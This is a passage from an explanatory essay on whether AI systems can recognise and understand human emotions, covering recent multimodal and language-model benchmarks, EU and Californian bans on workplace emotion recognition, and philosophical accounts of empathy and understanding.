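Those programs are several years old and analysed only faces. Newer models can also use posture, surroundings and sound, which should help when a face is ambiguous or hard to see. In *Face Is Not All You Need*, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models on MIME, a benchmark presented in November 2026. It has 2,000 video clips from social media and existing collections, divided evenly among the six basic emotions and neutral. The researchers left some clips intact. In others, they degraded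 the face, removed the sound or the picture, or both degraded the face and removed the sound.

Gemini-3.1-flash had the best overall F1, 46.6 out of 100, across intact clips and clips with missing information. On the intact clips alone, it scored 44.8, and the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0, scored 48.1. So these clips are hard for the models even when nothing is missing.

The effect of losing one channel is harder to judge from the results, because the conditions appear to use different clips and some of the differences in score probably come from how hard the clips were. When facial details were degraded, Gemini scored 49.8 with sound and 37.3 without it, which suggests that the voice helps a lot. But when the face was degraded more severely and there was no sound, Gemini scored 47.3, ten points higher than with the milder damage and no sound. GPT-5-mini got 27% of the intact clips right and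 50% of those with no picture.

Jia and colleagues also asked the models to describe the cues they detected and explain what emotion they inferred from them. Qwen3.5-plus, one of the seven models tested, graded the answers. Every model scored higher for describing the cues than for drawing conclusions from them. Having a model grade its own answers alongside its competitors' could have biased the marks, but they agreed closely with those of three human experts on a sample of 173 answers.

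Several of the models were small, cheap versions, so these results don't show the limit of what AI can do. The test also spread its clips evenly across emotions, unlike daily life, which can make a model look less reliable than it would be in use. Gemini recognised 68% of the neutral clips, but its F1 for neutral was only 0.41, which implies that about 70% of its "neutral" answers were wrong. In an office where most people feel nothing in particular most of the time, far more of those answers would be right.

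### Learning one person at a time

A developer could answer many of these objections by adapting the system to each user. A personal model could learn that one woman's face looks stern at rest, that another sounds sweetest when furious, and that Ana smiles more when the lobby is busy. Friends learn such things about each other, and in principle software could too.

Getting enough examples is difficult. Suppose the woman with the stern face lets a camera record her and rates her mood on her phone six times a day for two weeks. If she is angry in 5% of those 84 moments, the system has about four examples of her anger. At that rate, collecting 50 would take more than five months.

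One solution is to start with what is true of people in general and let her own data gradually take over:

Estimated rate = (n × her own rate + k × group rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of moments recorded from her, and k is the number of moments the group's rate counts as. Suppose she scowled in 40 of the 80 moments when she wasn't angry and in two of the four when she was. With k set to 20 and the earlier group rates, her estimated rate of scowling is (40 + 1) / 100 = 41% without anger and (2 + 6) / 24 = 33% with it. Since her scowls are no longer evidence of anger, the system should stop raising the alarm when she scowls.

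After two weeks, the system can recognise the call-centre operator's ordinary face fairly well but has very little data on her angry one. Personal models should therefore stop repeating false alarms much sooner than they learn to detect a rare emotion. They may need retraining when someone changes jobs or falls ill, and they depend on honest ratings, which the operator may not give to a system run by her employer.

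Such a model should be tested on clips from later weeks, because if clips from the same afternoon end up in both the training and the test data, the system may recognise the lighting or the clothes rather than the mood. The test should also compare it with a model that always gives the person's usual answer, since "not angry" would be right 95% of the time for this woman. If it clearly beat that model at matching her later self-reports, there would be good grounds for trusting its judgements about her, almost regardless of how well it worked for other people.

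### Decisions about individuals

How reliable a system needs to be depends on what people do with its answers. If an alert that is right 24% of the time leads a supervisor to offer someone a break, the false alarms do little harm. If each alert goes into a personnel file, about three-quarters of the entries will be false. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal commentary on the use of these systems in schools, notes that probabilistic claims about a student's inner state directly affect the student's daily life.

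Some companies and governments have decided that certain uses of emotion recognition should stop. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the technology from its facial-recognition products. Kang says the reason was the lack of scientific consensus that AI can recognise emotions reliably. He worries that companies will turn to voice analysis instead, which has the same problem.

The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual global turnover (Pingen, 2025).

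The Act's preamble cites "serious concerns" about the science, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, "and even within a single individual". It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings. In statistics, specificity is the share of cases without a condition that a test correctly clears. In the invented scowl example, the specificity was 95%, which was still too low for most alerts in the workplace to be correct.

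The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads the ban. They aren't binding, but they give many examples:

| Use | Under the ban |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks anger in its employees' voices | Banned |
| A call centre tracks anger in its customers' voices | Not banned |
| An employer infers a job applicant's emotions | Banned |
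| An employer uses AI to detect burnout or depression | Banned |
| Software warns a driver who is getting tired | Not banned, since fatigue is a physical state |
| A university tracks students' eyes to catch cheating in an online exam | Not banned |
| The same software also detects whether students are anxious | Banned |

Under the guidelines, concluding that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but noticing a smile does not. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it does not apply to software that judges emotion from the content of written text. The guidelines also interpret the exceptions narrowly. An employer may monitor stress only where it creates a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines, and may not use the data to assess performance. Helping autistic employees or students counts as a medical reason.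 The guidelines suggest that software could help them understand their colleagues' emotions, though it may misread some colleagues' expressions.

The first two rows of the table differ because an employee has much more to lose from a bad rating than a customer does, not because a customer's voice is better evidence of anger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives this imbalance of power as the main reason for limiting the ban to work and education. The fact that a call centre may legally analyse its customers' moods is therefore no evidence that the analysis works.

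The Act classes emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the ban on inferring emotions and added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Under the political deal described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, high-risk systems involving biometrics have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

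California adopted a similar rule for workplaces when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict workers' emotional states, with penalties of up to $500 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*). It has a narrow exemption for some federal defence, security and aerospace work. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes tools that collect employees' communications, so the law may also cover written messages, which the EU ban leaves out.

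Neither law exempts a system for being accurate. An employer who built a separate model of each worker's anger, and showed that the models were accurate, would still generally break the law in both places by using them to manage those workers.

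## What understanding someone's emotion requires

A hospital has just promoted Nadia, a nurse, to ward manager. A colleague asks how she feels about it, and she says "fine", rather flatly. In fact she is sad, because managers spend their days on rotas and budgets, and she became a nurse to look after patients.

A system analyses a recording of Nadia's answer and outputs "sadness". Suppose she would confirm that label in private, sadness is a sound category, and the system is right about her in particular nearly every time. It's still an open question whether naming her emotion correctly amounts to understanding it, or is even good evidence of understanding it.

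### From noticing to sharing

"Understanding how she feels" can refer to quite different achievements.

| What someone does | In Nadia's case |
|---|---|
| Detects an emotion | Notices that something is bothering her |
| Names it | Calls it sadness |
| Explains it | Knows that she is sad about leaving her patients, and that looking after them is why she became a nurse |
| Predicts what follows | Expects her to cheer up if she can keep two shifts a week on the ward, but not if the hospital offers more money |
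| Responds well | Asks what she will miss, instead of telling her to celebrate |
| Shares it | Feels a little sad too, about the same loss |

Accuracy on labelled datasets measures the ability to name an emotion. That ability doesn't guarantee the ability to explain the emotion, predict it or respond well to it, and none of these guarantees the others. A colleague might respond well to someone's sadness by making tea and listening, without knowing what is wrong. A con man might explain and predict that sadness accurately in order to exploit it.

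An explanation of Nadia's emotion has to include what it is about, why that matters to her and what would change it. If she were sad because a close friend had wanted the job, she might sound the same and get the same label, but extra shifts on the ward wouldn't help. The philosopher Ratcliffe points out in *Empathy without Simulation* that we can often see that someone is upset, less often what they are upset about, and still less often why.

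*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes emotion recognition, which it treats as a perception task, from understanding, which also requires a grasp of the causal relations among events, goals, beliefs and emotions.

Their example is Amy, who wants to go to a local state college while her parents prefer a private one. A friend who knows what Amy wants and sees that she is disappointed can infer that the state college has rejected her. Another friend, who knows her admission results but not her wishes, can infer from the same disappointment which college she wanted. Both friends reason from Amy's emotion to something else, whereas a test of labels only measures inferences to the emotion.

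### Cognitive and affective empathy

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) define cognitive empathy as understanding another person's thoughts and emotions, and affective empathy as sharing that person's feelings.

Cognitive empathy can require fairly little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* observes that the term often covers any knowledge of another person's state, however someone comes by it. In this sense, a colleague who has never met Nadia could have cognitive empathy for her by inferring that she is sad from having read that nurses often regret becoming managers.

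Affective empathy, in the strict sense, means sharing another person's emotion. To share Nadia's sadness, a colleague has to be sad about the same thing she is and be aware that he is responding to her, so he must already know part of the explanation for her sadness. If her gloom spreads to him and he has no idea where his low mood came from, that is emotional contagion. If he feels sorry for her without sharing her sadness, that is sympathy. If her mood only makes him uncomfortable, psychologists call it personal distress.

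Some researchers, such as the psychologist Martin Hoffman, define empathy more loosely, as having a feeling that suits the other person's situation better than your own. A child who doesn't yet know that she is seriously ill may be playing happily, and someone who feels sad watching her still counts as empathising.

Asking a machine questions probably can't show whether it has affective empathy. Williams and Rosman had language models rate their own reactions on a questionnaire, and the models scored far below people. But the answers only show how a model describes itself, so a score, whether high or low, is weak evidence of whether the model feels anything.

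### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers who study understanding usually contrast it with knowing a single fact. You can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why. Understanding involves seeing how things are connected, and Catherine Elgin and others argue that it enables people to do things that people without it can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate what will happen if one of its parts changes.

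Stephen Grimm compares this kind of understanding to a map of what depends on what, in which you can change one part and see how the others change. Someone with such a map of Nadia's situation could work out that she would be happier if she kept some of her shifts, and that the same promotion would have been a relief if patients had been wearing her out for years.

The best argument for this view is that people can know the right explanation and still not understand. Suppose someone tells the new receptionist that Nadia is sad because she will miss her patients. He would now pass a test that asked why she is sad. But if he tries to cheer her up by mentioning an even better-paid job at head office, he hasn't understood what he was told. Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so requires the ability to draw further conclusions from the explanation, and that hearing the explanation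 from someone else may not give a person that ability.

Philosophers disagree about how much ability understanding requires. Bradford Skow thinks that someone who knows litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but not how acid does that, doesn't understand why it turned red. Grimm thinks this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People chopping onions seem to understand why their eyes are watering, even if they know nothing about the mechanism, so perhaps the receptionist understands Nadia a little.

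Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can understand a person by luck. Suppose a colleague confuses Nadia with another nurse, who once told him at length how much she regretted leaving the ward, and everything he believes about Nadia as a result happens to be true. Jonathan Kvanvig would probably say that he understands her, because Kvanvig cares about whether someone's picture is accurate, coherent and fits the evidence they have. His example is a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns all the errors in a history book into truths. Grimm (2006) disagrees, arguing in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that luck can spoil understanding just as it spoils knowledge. On either view, one correct explanation may be a coincidence, and an evaluator needs further cases to find out.

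The ability view fits well with "theory theory", the idea that people read one another by applying a largely unspoken theory of how beliefs, desires and feelings work. If they do, software that had learned the theory could read people too. The main difficulty is that children can read other people to some extent before they are old enough to have worked out a theory, and it's unclear what an inborn theory would look like.

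### Understanding as having or recreating the feeling

Simulation theorists think that people understand others' emotions by using themselves as a model. To find out how Nadia feels, you imagine being in her situation, note how you would react and attribute that reaction to her. Alvin Goldman and Karsten Stueber, two leading simulation theorists, distinguish an automatic response to other people's expressions from a deliberate effort to reconstruct their perspective.

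This describes how people usually understand a feeling, so it is an objection to machines only if there is no other way to understand one.

One argument for this stronger claim comes from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has grown up in a black-and-white room and so doesn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, someone who had never felt sad could know every cause and effect of Nadia's sadness and still not know how she feels, in the sense most people mean. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't felt it, even if she uses the word correctly. In *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, Goldie (2002) argues that the impersonal concepts of science can't fully capture what emotional feelings are like for the person who has them.

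In a chapter of Petraschka and Werner's *Empathy’s Role in Understanding Persons, Literature, and Art* (2024), Stueber makes a different argument, about reasons. He imagines a man who tries to stand on his left leg for two days because he wants to. This explanation leaves us baffled until we learn that the man is trying to set a world record. A desire makes sense of an action only if we can see how it fits with other things the person believes and cares about. We have no theory that identifies which of someone's countless beliefs are relevant, so Stueber thinks we have to rely on our own sense of relevance and think the situation through from their point of view.

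He also describes a case of prediction without understanding. He can follow the reasoning of people who refuse vaccines and predict what they will do, but they still puzzle him because he can't imagine accepting their premises. A defender of the ability view could reply that his predictions are too limited. If he could also say what would change their minds, he might be less puzzled.

Stueber's argument about relevance is also less of an obstacle for machines than it once was. Language models can often pick out which facts in a story matter to a character without being given a list of relevant facts. Either they do something that resembles simulation or there is another way to judge relevance.

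Having the same feeling as someone isn't enough to understand their emotion. The anthropologist Renato Rosaldo lived with the Ilongot in the Philippines, whose older men told him that the rage in their grief made them want to cut off people's heads. He could make little sense of this until his wife died in an accident in 1981 and his own grief was full of rage. Stueber doubts that this rage explained headhunting, since Rosaldo didn't want to kill anyone. To understand why grief led to headhunting among the Ilongot, Rosaldo needed to know about their way of life. Taking a head was an initiation for young men, after which they could marry more easily, and the raids let older men recover some of the energy of their youth.

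Imagining someone's situation also may not be enough to tell you which emotion they feel. You can imagine a student who is about to take an oral exam as terrified or confident. To decide which is right, you need to know something about her, and theory theorists say that it is mainly this knowledge that lets you understand how she feels.

Goldie emphasises what feelings are like, but he doesn't think we explain them by sharing them. In *How We Think of Others’ Emotions*, he argues that contagion, empathy, imagining yourself in someone's shoes and sympathy all fail to provide understanding and explanation. He later added that some moods and character traits are impossible to simulate. For example, gloom may affect how a person sees everything partly because she doesn't notice it, and an observer who knows about the gloom can't imagine being affected by it without noticing.

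Stueber thinks that sharing a feeling has no special power by itself to explain what someone does, and that its main value is the emotional support it gives. After developing arthritis in his hip, as his father had years earlier, he felt that he understood his father differently. But he had been able to tell that his father was in pain before he had arthritis himself.

### Understanding as a conversation

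A man who lost a parent years ago meets a woman whose mother has just died, and says, "I know just how you feel." He may be recalling his own loss vividly, but she feels he hasn't understood her at all. Ratcliffe uses this case to argue that copying a feeling isn't what makes someone empathic. The man is describing his own grief, or grief in general. Ratcliffe thinks empathy begins when you stop assuming the other person is like you, and develops as you ask, listen and revise your understanding.

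Suppose Nadia's colleague says, "You must be sad about leaving your patients." She thinks about it and says that's part of it, but mostly she knows she is a good nurse and has no idea whether she will be a good manager. His explanation was only half right, and Nadia may not have known this herself until he asked, in which case "fine" was an incomplete answer rather than a lie. Ratcliffe notes that this kind of exchange often changes the experience as well as revealing it, so the listener is trying to understand a feeling that may change as they talk.

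The best argument for requiring such a relation is that an outsider's reading of a living person's emotion is only a hypothesis, and that person can object to it. An outsider who never gives her the chance to object misses the best available evidence. *Who needs empathy?* (Coeckelbergh, 2007) also starts from conversation, and proposes that in contexts of help and care both people shift perspective.

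This is too strong as a strict requirement. A biographer who has read hundreds of letters by a man who died a century ago may understand him better than his neighbours did. Ratcliffe accepts that people can empathise to some degree with historical figures, though usually more vaguely. Nadia could also be wrong about her own feelings, as the man who denied being angry at dinner may have been. It seems more reasonable to require that anyone who claims to understand Nadia would change their mind if she gave them good reason to.

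Ratcliffe is also defending an account of empathy, not of understanding in general. He thinks simply recognising that someone's experience differs from yours can count as empathy, but this recognition explains very little about that person.

### A table that is always right

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge list of sensible answers that its programmers compiled. The machine could pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

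A lookup table for emotion recognition would store every possible recording next to the correct emotion. It would score 100% on any dataset and output "sadness" for Nadia. But it would contain no information about patients or wards, and we couldn't use it to work out whether a pay rise would help.

Suppose the table's builders add the right answer to every question anyone could ask about her, including what she would feel if things were different. If understanding only required correct answers, the enlarged table would understand her. Grimm's version of the ability view can deny that it does, because the table contains no map of how the answers depend on each other. Someone could change the entry about ward shifts without changing any other. This defence requires an evaluator to know something about how a system arrives at its answers, as well as whether they are right.

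Nobody could build the enlarged table. If a situation has 300 features, each present or absent, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. That is about 10⁹⁰, more than the atoms in the observable universe. A real system that does well on new combinations must have found some pattern much shorter than the table, though it may not be the pattern we hoped for.

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is a stronger objection to the ability view. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written replies convince Chinese speakers outside the room that he knows the language. Searle concludes that neither the man nor a computer can understand anything just by following rules for handling symbols. Critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, which might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. If Searle is right, no number of correct answers can establish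 understanding. Enough varied answers might if his critics are right, but a one-word label still wouldn't.

### The stranger and the friend

An observant stranger names Nadia's moods correctly nine times out of ten, and her friend Omar does so six times out of ten. On the day of her promotion, the stranger says that she is sad and Omar says that she is angry. But Omar also correctly predicts that she will be miserable in the new job unless she can keep some of her shifts on the ward.

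An accuracy test would rank the stranger first. On the ability view, Omar understands Nadia better because he can explain and predict more about her, even though he has the wrong word for what she feels. He also understands her better on the conversation view, as long as he listens when she tells him that she isn't angry. On the simulation view, we can't rank them until we know which of them has felt something similar or can imagine it.

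This example slightly overstates how well friends understand each other. Research by the psychologist Frank Keil suggests that people often think they understand how a helicopter or a bicycle works when they don't, and they may overrate their understanding of their friends in the same way. Omar deserves credit for understanding Nadia because his prediction came true, not because he has known her for years. His choice of word also matters, because if he had thought she was delighted, he would have been explaining a feeling she didn't have.

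### The clinician who has never despaired

On a strict simulation view, a psychiatrist who has never felt anything like her patient's despair can't understand it. L. A. Paul similarly argues that people without children can't know what it would be like to have them, and so can't choose rationally whether to do so.

The psychiatrist may nevertheless know what sets off the despair, recognise its early signs and know what has helped before. Recreating the despair in herself might even get in her way. Ratcliffe discusses patients to whom other people seem dead. A clinician who reproduced that experience in herself would lose her sense of the patient as a person with feelings, which she needs to empathise with him. Ratcliffe also cites reports that patients can be quite moved when an interviewer simply asks about such experiences.

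Many defenders of simulation hold the milder view that knowing what a feeling is like comes in degrees. The psychiatrist can approximate the feeling from her own worst moments, her patients' descriptions and perhaps novels. The approximation would still be incomplete, and a patient who says "you don't know what it's like" would be right. But the psychiatrist could truthfully answer that she knows why he feels this way and what might help.

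### The best case for the inference

We can't see Omar's grasp of Nadia's situation, but we infer it because he keeps getting different kinds of things right, and the best explanation is that he understands her. It seems fair to reason about software in the same way. If a system can name people's emotions, explain them and predict what would change them, for thousands of people in unfamiliar situations, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had no grasp of how emotions work. Gandhi and colleagues use similar reasoning. They found that language models largely agreed with people on several kinds of inference, and concluded that the models seem to have a conceptual understanding of emotions.

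This argument is strong, but how strong depends on how poorly other explanations account for the same success. The main alternative is that the system relies on many stereotypes about situations: promotions make people happy, funerals make them sad, and someone who says "fine" in a flat voice isn't fine. A system with enough of these stereotypes would do well on most questions, because most people react in the usual way most of the time.

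A correct answer is evidence that a system understands people only if a system that relies on stereotypes alone would be less likely to give it. Suppose both systems would judge 90% of ordinary reactions correctly. Even a million correct answers about such reactions would then be no evidence of understanding.

Now take people who react unusually, for reasons the system has been given. Suppose understanding would get 70% of these cases right and stereotypes only 10%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of understanding by 7. Each wrong answer divides them by 3, because stereotypes would fail 90% of the time and understanding 30%. With seven right and three wrong, the odds change by a factor of

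7⁷ / 3³ ≈ 30,500

Ten unusual cases can therefore provide stronger evidence than any number of ordinary ones. The calculation assumes the cases are independent and compares understanding with only one other explanation.

Gandhi and colleagues used scenarios in which the crudest stereotypes fail. In some versions Amy wants to go to the state college and in others the private one, so a system that assumed everyone prefers private colleges would often be wrong. The scenarios do not rule out the slightly better stereotype that people are happy when they get what they want. The researchers also treated the answer most participants chose as correct. This is a sensible way to test whether models reason as people do about an invented character, but it means that a system scores well by expecting what most people would expect.

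Evaluators also need to rule out more ordinary explanations for a system's success. The system may have seen the questions and their answers during training, or the wording may give the answer away. Its descriptions of a person's feelings may also be vague enough to fit anyone. For example, many newly promoted people would find "Part of you is pleased, but you are wondering what you will lose" perceptive.

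People who understand someone may rely on generalisations, but they give them up when facts about that person contradict them. Omar expects Nadia to miss her patients partly because nurses often do. A theory theorist might say that understanding people just is having a good set of generalisations, and there may be no sharp line between understanding and relying on stereotypes. But if Nadia mentions that patients have exhausted her for years and Omar still thinks she is sad to leave them, he is relying on the stereotype of the devoted nurse rather than understanding her.

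### Where the three views agree

The table applies each view to a system judging how Nadia feels. It uses the strict form of the simulation view and the milder form of the conversation view.

| What the system can do | Ability view | Simulation view | Conversation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only names her emotion | Doesn't understand | Doesn't understand | Doesn't understand |
| Also explains it, predicts what follows and handles what-ifs | Understands | Understands only if it has had or can recreate such feelings | Doesn't understand if it ignores her objections |
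| Also revises its reading when she gives it good reason to | Understands | Understands only if it has had or can recreate such feelings | Understands |

The top row is the same throughout, and it would stay the same even if the system were right about every recording. All three views also require knowing what Nadia is sad about. Without that, a system can't tell what would change her mood, can't share her sadness rather than merely catch it, and gives her little to correct.

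The two sides disagree about whether a system that does everything in the table but feels nothing understands a person's emotion. More test questions wouldn't settle this, because both sides could accept all the system's answers as correct and still disagree about whether understanding requires feeling.

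## Tests of emotional reasoning and response

Psychologists have long used tests of emotional intelligence to measure how well people explain, predict and manage emotions. Researchers now give the same tests to language models. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The researchers' own British and American volunteers averaged 62% on shortened versions of two of the tests.

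### How the tests get their answers

In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Alfonso is fictional, so the answer can't be checked by asking him. The answer key is based on appraisal theory, which links each emotion to particular judgements about a situation. The theory links relief to something unpleasant going away, so only "relief" scores a point, although plenty of people would be overjoyed.

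The five tests get their answer keys in different ways:

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What a character most likely feels | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions a character feels | Cues that theory and research link to each emotion | 85% | 67% |
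| Situational Test of Emotion Management | What a character should do | Experts' judgement | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | What they themselves would think | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What they would do about someone else's emotion | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The widest gaps between models and people are on the two Geneva Emotional Competence tests, but there is reason to distrust the gap on the regulation test. Test-takers pick two of four thoughts, two of which count as helpful. Picking both helpful thoughts earns a point and picking one earns half a point, so picking at random would average 50%. People scored only 56%, but the test asks what they would think, not what they ought to think. In one item, the test-taker finishes a big project and the boss complains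 about the neglected ones. Someone may know that brooding about the boss's unfairness doesn't help and still truthfully answer that they would brood. A language model is never in that situation, so the gap probably overstates how much more the models know.

### What most people would feel

*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers' summary for general readers, includes an item in which Alex suddenly feels afraid while walking home. The test-taker has to choose the likely cause from forgotten keys, laughter, a barking dog behind a fence and footsteps in a dark alley. The correct answer is the footsteps. If a dog had bitten Alex as a child, the cause might well be the dog, but the item doesn't mention Alex's childhood, so the best answer is whatever would frighten most people.

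A high score on such tests is therefore good evidence that a model can identify what usually causes an emotion and what usually helps. But a test that gives only the typical facts about a character can't show whether a model would detect when someone isn't typical.

The models might also have seen the questions in training, since three of the tests have published item lists. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the models did best on the regulation test, whose copyrighted items the researchers could not print. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and volunteers rated 88% of its scenarios as not very similar to any original. On average, people found the new tests as hard as the old ones, but some versions differed widely in difficulty from their originals. People scored 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the emotion management test and 69% on the original, but only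 47% on its version of the emotion knowledge test, compared with 68% on the original.

Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong on the emotion understanding test may be reasonable. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated some of one model's "wrong" answers, and some turned out to be reasonable readings of the situation. The article also points out that the test only covers naming the right emotion, not whether a person's response to it would help.

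A test of emotional understanding can also end up ranking models by general ability. Paech (2023) asked models to estimate how intensely characters in a written dialogue felt various emotions. Across models, the scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. This doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same skill. Foot size and vocabulary also correlate in children, because both grow with age. But if models that are better at one thing are better at nearly everything, a high score is weak evidence of emotional understanding in particular.

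### Stories built from parts

Gandhi and colleagues varied what their characters want and believe, as in the story of Amy, the college applicant. They started from a template in which an outcome, together with two appraisals of it, causes an emotion. A language model then filled in the template. For Amy, it wrote two possible wishes, two beliefs about how much influence she has over the decision, and two outcomes. Combining these gives eight versions of the story. The theory assigns an emotion to each version:

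| | Amy thinks she can influence the decision | Amy thinks it is mostly luck |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the college she wants | Joyful | Grateful |
| She gets the other one | Frustrated | Disappointed |

The researchers could then hide any one of the four parts and ask for it, which gives four questions for each of a story's eight versions, or 32 items per story. Using 20 stories, each with and without a computer-generated face showing the emotion, brings the total to 1,280 items.

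In half of the stories, the appraisals were about whether the outcome was safe and whether the character expected it. For these stories, the theory's emotions matched people's answers only 41% of the time, while one person's answer matched the majority's 69% of the time. According to the theory, someone who expects to be safe and is safe feels relieved, but many people would use "relieved" only for a narrow escape. A model that followed the theory perfectly would have disagreed with most people. Alfonso's test could have the same problem, since its key also comes from appraisal theory.

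Gandhi and colleagues therefore replaced the theory's labels with the majority answer of about 20 people per question, from 567 participants in all. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude's results on the text-only stories show how uneven the models were:

| What was hidden | Claude's match with the majority | One person's match with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion, in stories like Amy's | 62% | 64% |
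| Whether the character felt in control | 87% | 73% |
| The outcome, in stories about safety | 89% | 76% |
| Whether the character felt safe | 61% | 70% |

Guessing would score 25% on emotion, which had four options, and 50% on the others, so 61% on safety is weak. The scores on control and outcome are impressive because Claude predicted the majority's answers better than a typical participant did.

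Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with people by about seven percentage points on average. Adding a face raised agreement about the emotion by nine points, but lowered Claude's score for inferring the outcome in stories like Amy's from 87% to 73%. Seeing Amy's face as well as hearing her story would not normally make a friend less sure which college had accepted her.

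### Recognising an emotion and replying to it

Choosing the right answer about a person's feelings and knowing what to say to them are different skills. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both with FACET, a set of 480 items in Chinese and English. In 300 of them, the model chooses from fixed options, for instance to name or predict an emotion or to judge how serious a crisis is. In the other 180, it writes a reply to someone describing a problem. Another model compares the replies two at a time, and each tested model gets a rating that rises with each win, as in chess.

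| Model | Correct on fixed-answer items (Chinese / English) | Rank for replies (Chinese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% / 57.4% | 3rd / 7th |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% / 53.8% | 9th / 8th |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% / 53.4% | 7th / 6th |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% / 47.1% | 8th / 4th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% / 44.0% | 4th / 2nd |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 54.2% / 49.7% | 1st / 5th |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% / 46.9% | 2nd / 1st |
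| Qwen3-235B | 47.1% / 39.8% | 6th / 9th |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% / 43.7% | 5th / 3rd |

GPT-5 ranked second on the fixed-answer items in both languages but near the bottom for its replies. Kimi K2 ranked seventh on the fixed-answer items in one language and sixth in the other, but was among the top two for replies. When the judge preferred one of the two models' English replies, it chose GPT-5's 1.4% of the time.

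Across all nine models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3 in each language, so we can't assume that a model that recognises emotions well will also reply well. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so the results don't show that good recognition makes replies worse.

Despite its low average in English, GPT-5 came second only to Kimi K2 at helping users cope with their emotions, though it came last at matching their tone and at sounding natural. It was also much better than Kimi K2 at judging the severity of a crisis, scoring 73% to Kimi K2's 51% in Chinese. This ability could matter more than a warm tone for someone who may be suicidal.

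All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones, in both languages. In one item, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend. He claims he was only clearing his phone's memory. She replies that they seem to be having such a nice chat and asks whether he wants her to leave them to it. She means the opposite of what she says, and the answer key lists dissatisfaction and anger. In English, GPT-5 scored 60% on open emotions and 32% on hidden ones. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38% on hidden ones.

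These figures are lower than they would be on an easier test because models had to pick from 62 emotions and only an exact match counted. "Resentment" would presumably be wrong for Mary, even though it is close to anger. But the researchers scored open emotions the same way, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain why hidden ones were harder.

The answer key is also debatable in places. In one item, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything odd about the groom. He has just seen what looks like infidelity, but he doesn't know what the couple have agreed. According to the key, he should advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. Suggesting that she talk to the groom is marked wrong, though many sensible people would do so. Psychologists and psychotherapists developed and checked the items, which is a good reason to take their answers seriously, but those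 answers are still judgements rather than facts.

### What the judge prefers

GPT-5 may have lost partly because of how it writes. In one dialogue item, a woman has cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift. The week before, he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao pointed out that he could remember a colleague's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered a structured set of options for talking to him.

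Doubao's reply addressed the detail that made the evening painful, which is some evidence that it understood what she was upset about. But GPT-5 might have noticed the same detail and mainly given advice instead. Some people who describe a bad evening want sympathy, and others want to know what to say to their husband. This woman is invented, so we can't ask her which reply she would prefer.

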